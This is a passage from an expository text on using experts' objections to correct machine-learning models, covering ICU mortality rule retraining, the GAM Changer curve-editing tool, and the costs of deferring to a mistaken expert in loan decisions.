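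Feedback can settle a dispute over a feature only if it concerns that feature. The bank could tell the officer, "You refused 40 applicants with long tenure whom the model would have approved," but it can't report how many would have repaid, because it never lent to them. To learn how often such applicants repay, it could approve a small random share of them and record the results, though this would cause some extra defaults.

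One officer's cases would rarely be enough to settle the disagreement. Suppose 20 percent of borrowers with short tenure default, and 15 percent of those with long tenure. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, the bank would need about 900 loans of each kind. A year of one officer's loans would be too few, so the bank would have to pool the records of many officers, and by then the local economy might have changed.

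The employment service was better placed to give such feedback, because it could eventually see what happened to everyone who registered, whatever rating the counselor had chosen.

### Using experts' objections to correct a model

So far the model has stayed the same while people adjusted to it. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, worked in the other direction and used clinicians' disagreements to find faults in a model and retrain it. They started with the records of 24,508 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital and a model that predicted who would die there. The method has five steps:

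1. Turn the model into simple rules. The researchers trained many small decision trees, converted their branches into rules, and used LASSO to keep the 126 most useful. Each rule describes a group of patients, such as those over 75 with low blood pressure.
2. Ask experts about each group. Fifteen clinicians rated whether its patients were more or less likely to die than patients in general, on a five-point scale, without seeing the actual death rate.
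3. Rank the 126 groups twice, once by the clinicians' average rating and once by the actual death rate. The gap between the two ranks measures the conflict.
4. Investigate the rules with the largest gaps.
5. Retrain the model with less weight on the disputed rules, or without them.

The clinicians needed 41 minutes on average to rate all 126 groups, which is far less work than reviewing thousands of patients. They agreed with the data about most of the groups. The largest gaps had several different causes:

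| Patients | Clinicians' view of the risk | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Low score for consciousness | Higher than the data showed | The records gave the lowest score to patients with a breathing tube |
| High level of oxygen in the blood | Lower than the data showed | The model was using the measurement to detect breathing tubes |
| Elderly but otherwise stable | Higher than the data showed | The clinicians overestimated the risk of old age |
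| High levels of urea or bilirubin | Lower than the data showed | The clinicians underestimated a known danger |

The first error arose because staff can't properly test the responses of a patient with a breathing tube. The database gave these patients the lowest possible score, as if they were deeply unconscious. Of the 6,493 patients with a tube, 19 percent died, compared with 28 percent of the 1,236 patients without one whose low scores were real. The combined death rate was about 20 percent, so the model underestimated the danger of a very low score.

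The oxygen error arose partly because the measurement was missing for 54 percent of patients and the researchers had filled each gap with the average, 332.6. Two of the rules had cutoffs just above that average, at about 337 and 342, so they picked out patients with a real measurement. Most of these patients had a breathing tube, while nearly all patients with no measurement did not. Among patients above the 337 cutoff, 13 percent of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6 percent of the others. The clinicians were right that plenty of oxygen is a good sign, but in these records a high value also tended to identify patients who needed a machine to breathe.

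Removing the disputed rules made the model slightly worse on other patients from the original records, as expected, because those records contained the same errors. The smaller model did better than the full model on a corrected version of the database and on new patients from 2008 to 2012. It also needed only about 400 training cases to reach its best performance, compared with about 800 for the full model. But performance fell when the researchers kept only the 53 rules on which clinicians' judgments most closely matched the data. The method also gave no advantage when they trained and tested the model on the newer database.

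The faulty model would therefore have scored better on an ordinary test with held-out patients. Gennatas and colleagues recommend using separate data, ideally from another hospital, to choose how many rules to drop, although all of their own data came from one hospital.

### Editing a curve by hand

Experts can also change a learned relation directly if the model has a suitable form. The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues was an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

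$$\text{risk score} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$$

Each $f$ is a curve that a person can look at and redraw without altering the others. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for editing these curves. The user can select part of a curve and flatten it, smooth it, force it to keep rising, or remove its effect. After each edit, the tool recalculates the model's accuracy and shows which kinds of patients the edit affects. It also keeps a history so that anyone can undo the edit.

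The team used it with a physician to repair the pneumonia model. They removed the effect of asthma, which gave patients with asthma an average risk, although their true risk without special care may be higher. They also flattened the implausible drop in risk after age 100. An edit to a rare group can do a lot of damage there and barely change overall accuracy. Here, accuracy fell by only 0.0004, or two extra mistakes in the sample of 5,000 patients, but both were among the 28 patients the edit affected.

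Some edits reflect values more than facts. In a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a physician raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure, even though many of those readings were probably errors, because a false alarm seemed better than a missed case. Wang and colleagues would make different edits for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms can do more harm.

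Seven data scientists tried the tool on a loan model. The model predicted that people with almost no debt were less likely to repay than people with a little. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people with no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of those five removed the pattern anyway, one because the model shouldn't "punish people with no debt." Another was uncomfortable changing it without asking finance experts, and another deliberately kept it. Lenders in the study also had a legal reason to remove puzzling relations, because they must explain refusals to applicants.

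Models that process text or images don't usually have curves like these to redraw. *Abstraction Alignment* (2024) instead measures how closely what a model has learned matches a graph of human concepts. The graph links specific concepts to more general ones, such as "cardiologist" to "doctor" or "Montreal" to "Quebec." These links can't express a belief such as "long tenure makes default more likely," so the method addresses a different sort of conflict from the loan officer's.

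### What happens if the expert is wrong?

Suppose the bank refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 25 percent. The officer who saw the factory close persuades the bank to change the contribution of long tenure from −5 points to +6. Every long-serving applicant's predicted risk rises by 11 points, so the bank now refuses the ones whose risk was between 14 and 25 percent before the edit.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 applicants have long tenure, that 30 of them fall in this range, and that six of the 30 would default. The edit avoids six bad loans but turns away 24 people who would have repaid, a net increase of 18 wrong decisions. Overall accuracy falls by 1.8 percentage points, and accuracy for applicants with long tenure falls by 18 points. The edit also affects every similar applicant at every branch, whereas an override would have affected only one person. Because the bank stops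 lending to these applicants, it no longer sees the repayments that would show the officer was wrong.

Measuring success by agreement with experts would hide this damage. *Incorporating Experts' Judgment into Machine Learning Models* (2023) describes a method that moves predictions much closer to an expert's judgment with little loss of accuracy. This is useful if the expert knows something the data can't show, such as a law of physics or a lesson from long clinical experience, but if the expert is mistaken, it moves the predictions closer to the mistake.

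The retraining method of Gennatas and colleagues carries a similar risk. In one version, the penalty on each rule is

$$\text{penalty}_k = \lambda\,\frac{|\Delta_k|}{s_k}\,|c_k|$$

where $c_k$ is the rule's weight in the model, $\Delta_k$ is the gap between the two rankings, and $s_k$ measures how much the clinicians' ratings varied. The setting $\lambda$ controls how far the model defers to the clinicians. A gap of 40 places counts twice as much if the clinicians' ratings varied by 1 point as it does if they varied by 2.

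The formula doesn't account for the cause of the gap, so it treats an error in the data the same way as an error by the experts. One rule that exposed the breathing-tube error had a gap of 43 places, and a sound rule about urea and bilirubin had a gap of 37. With equal variation in the ratings, the two would get nearly the same penalty per unit of weight. Consulting more clinicians might not help, because if they all made the same mistake, their ratings would vary less and the penalty on the sound rule would increase.
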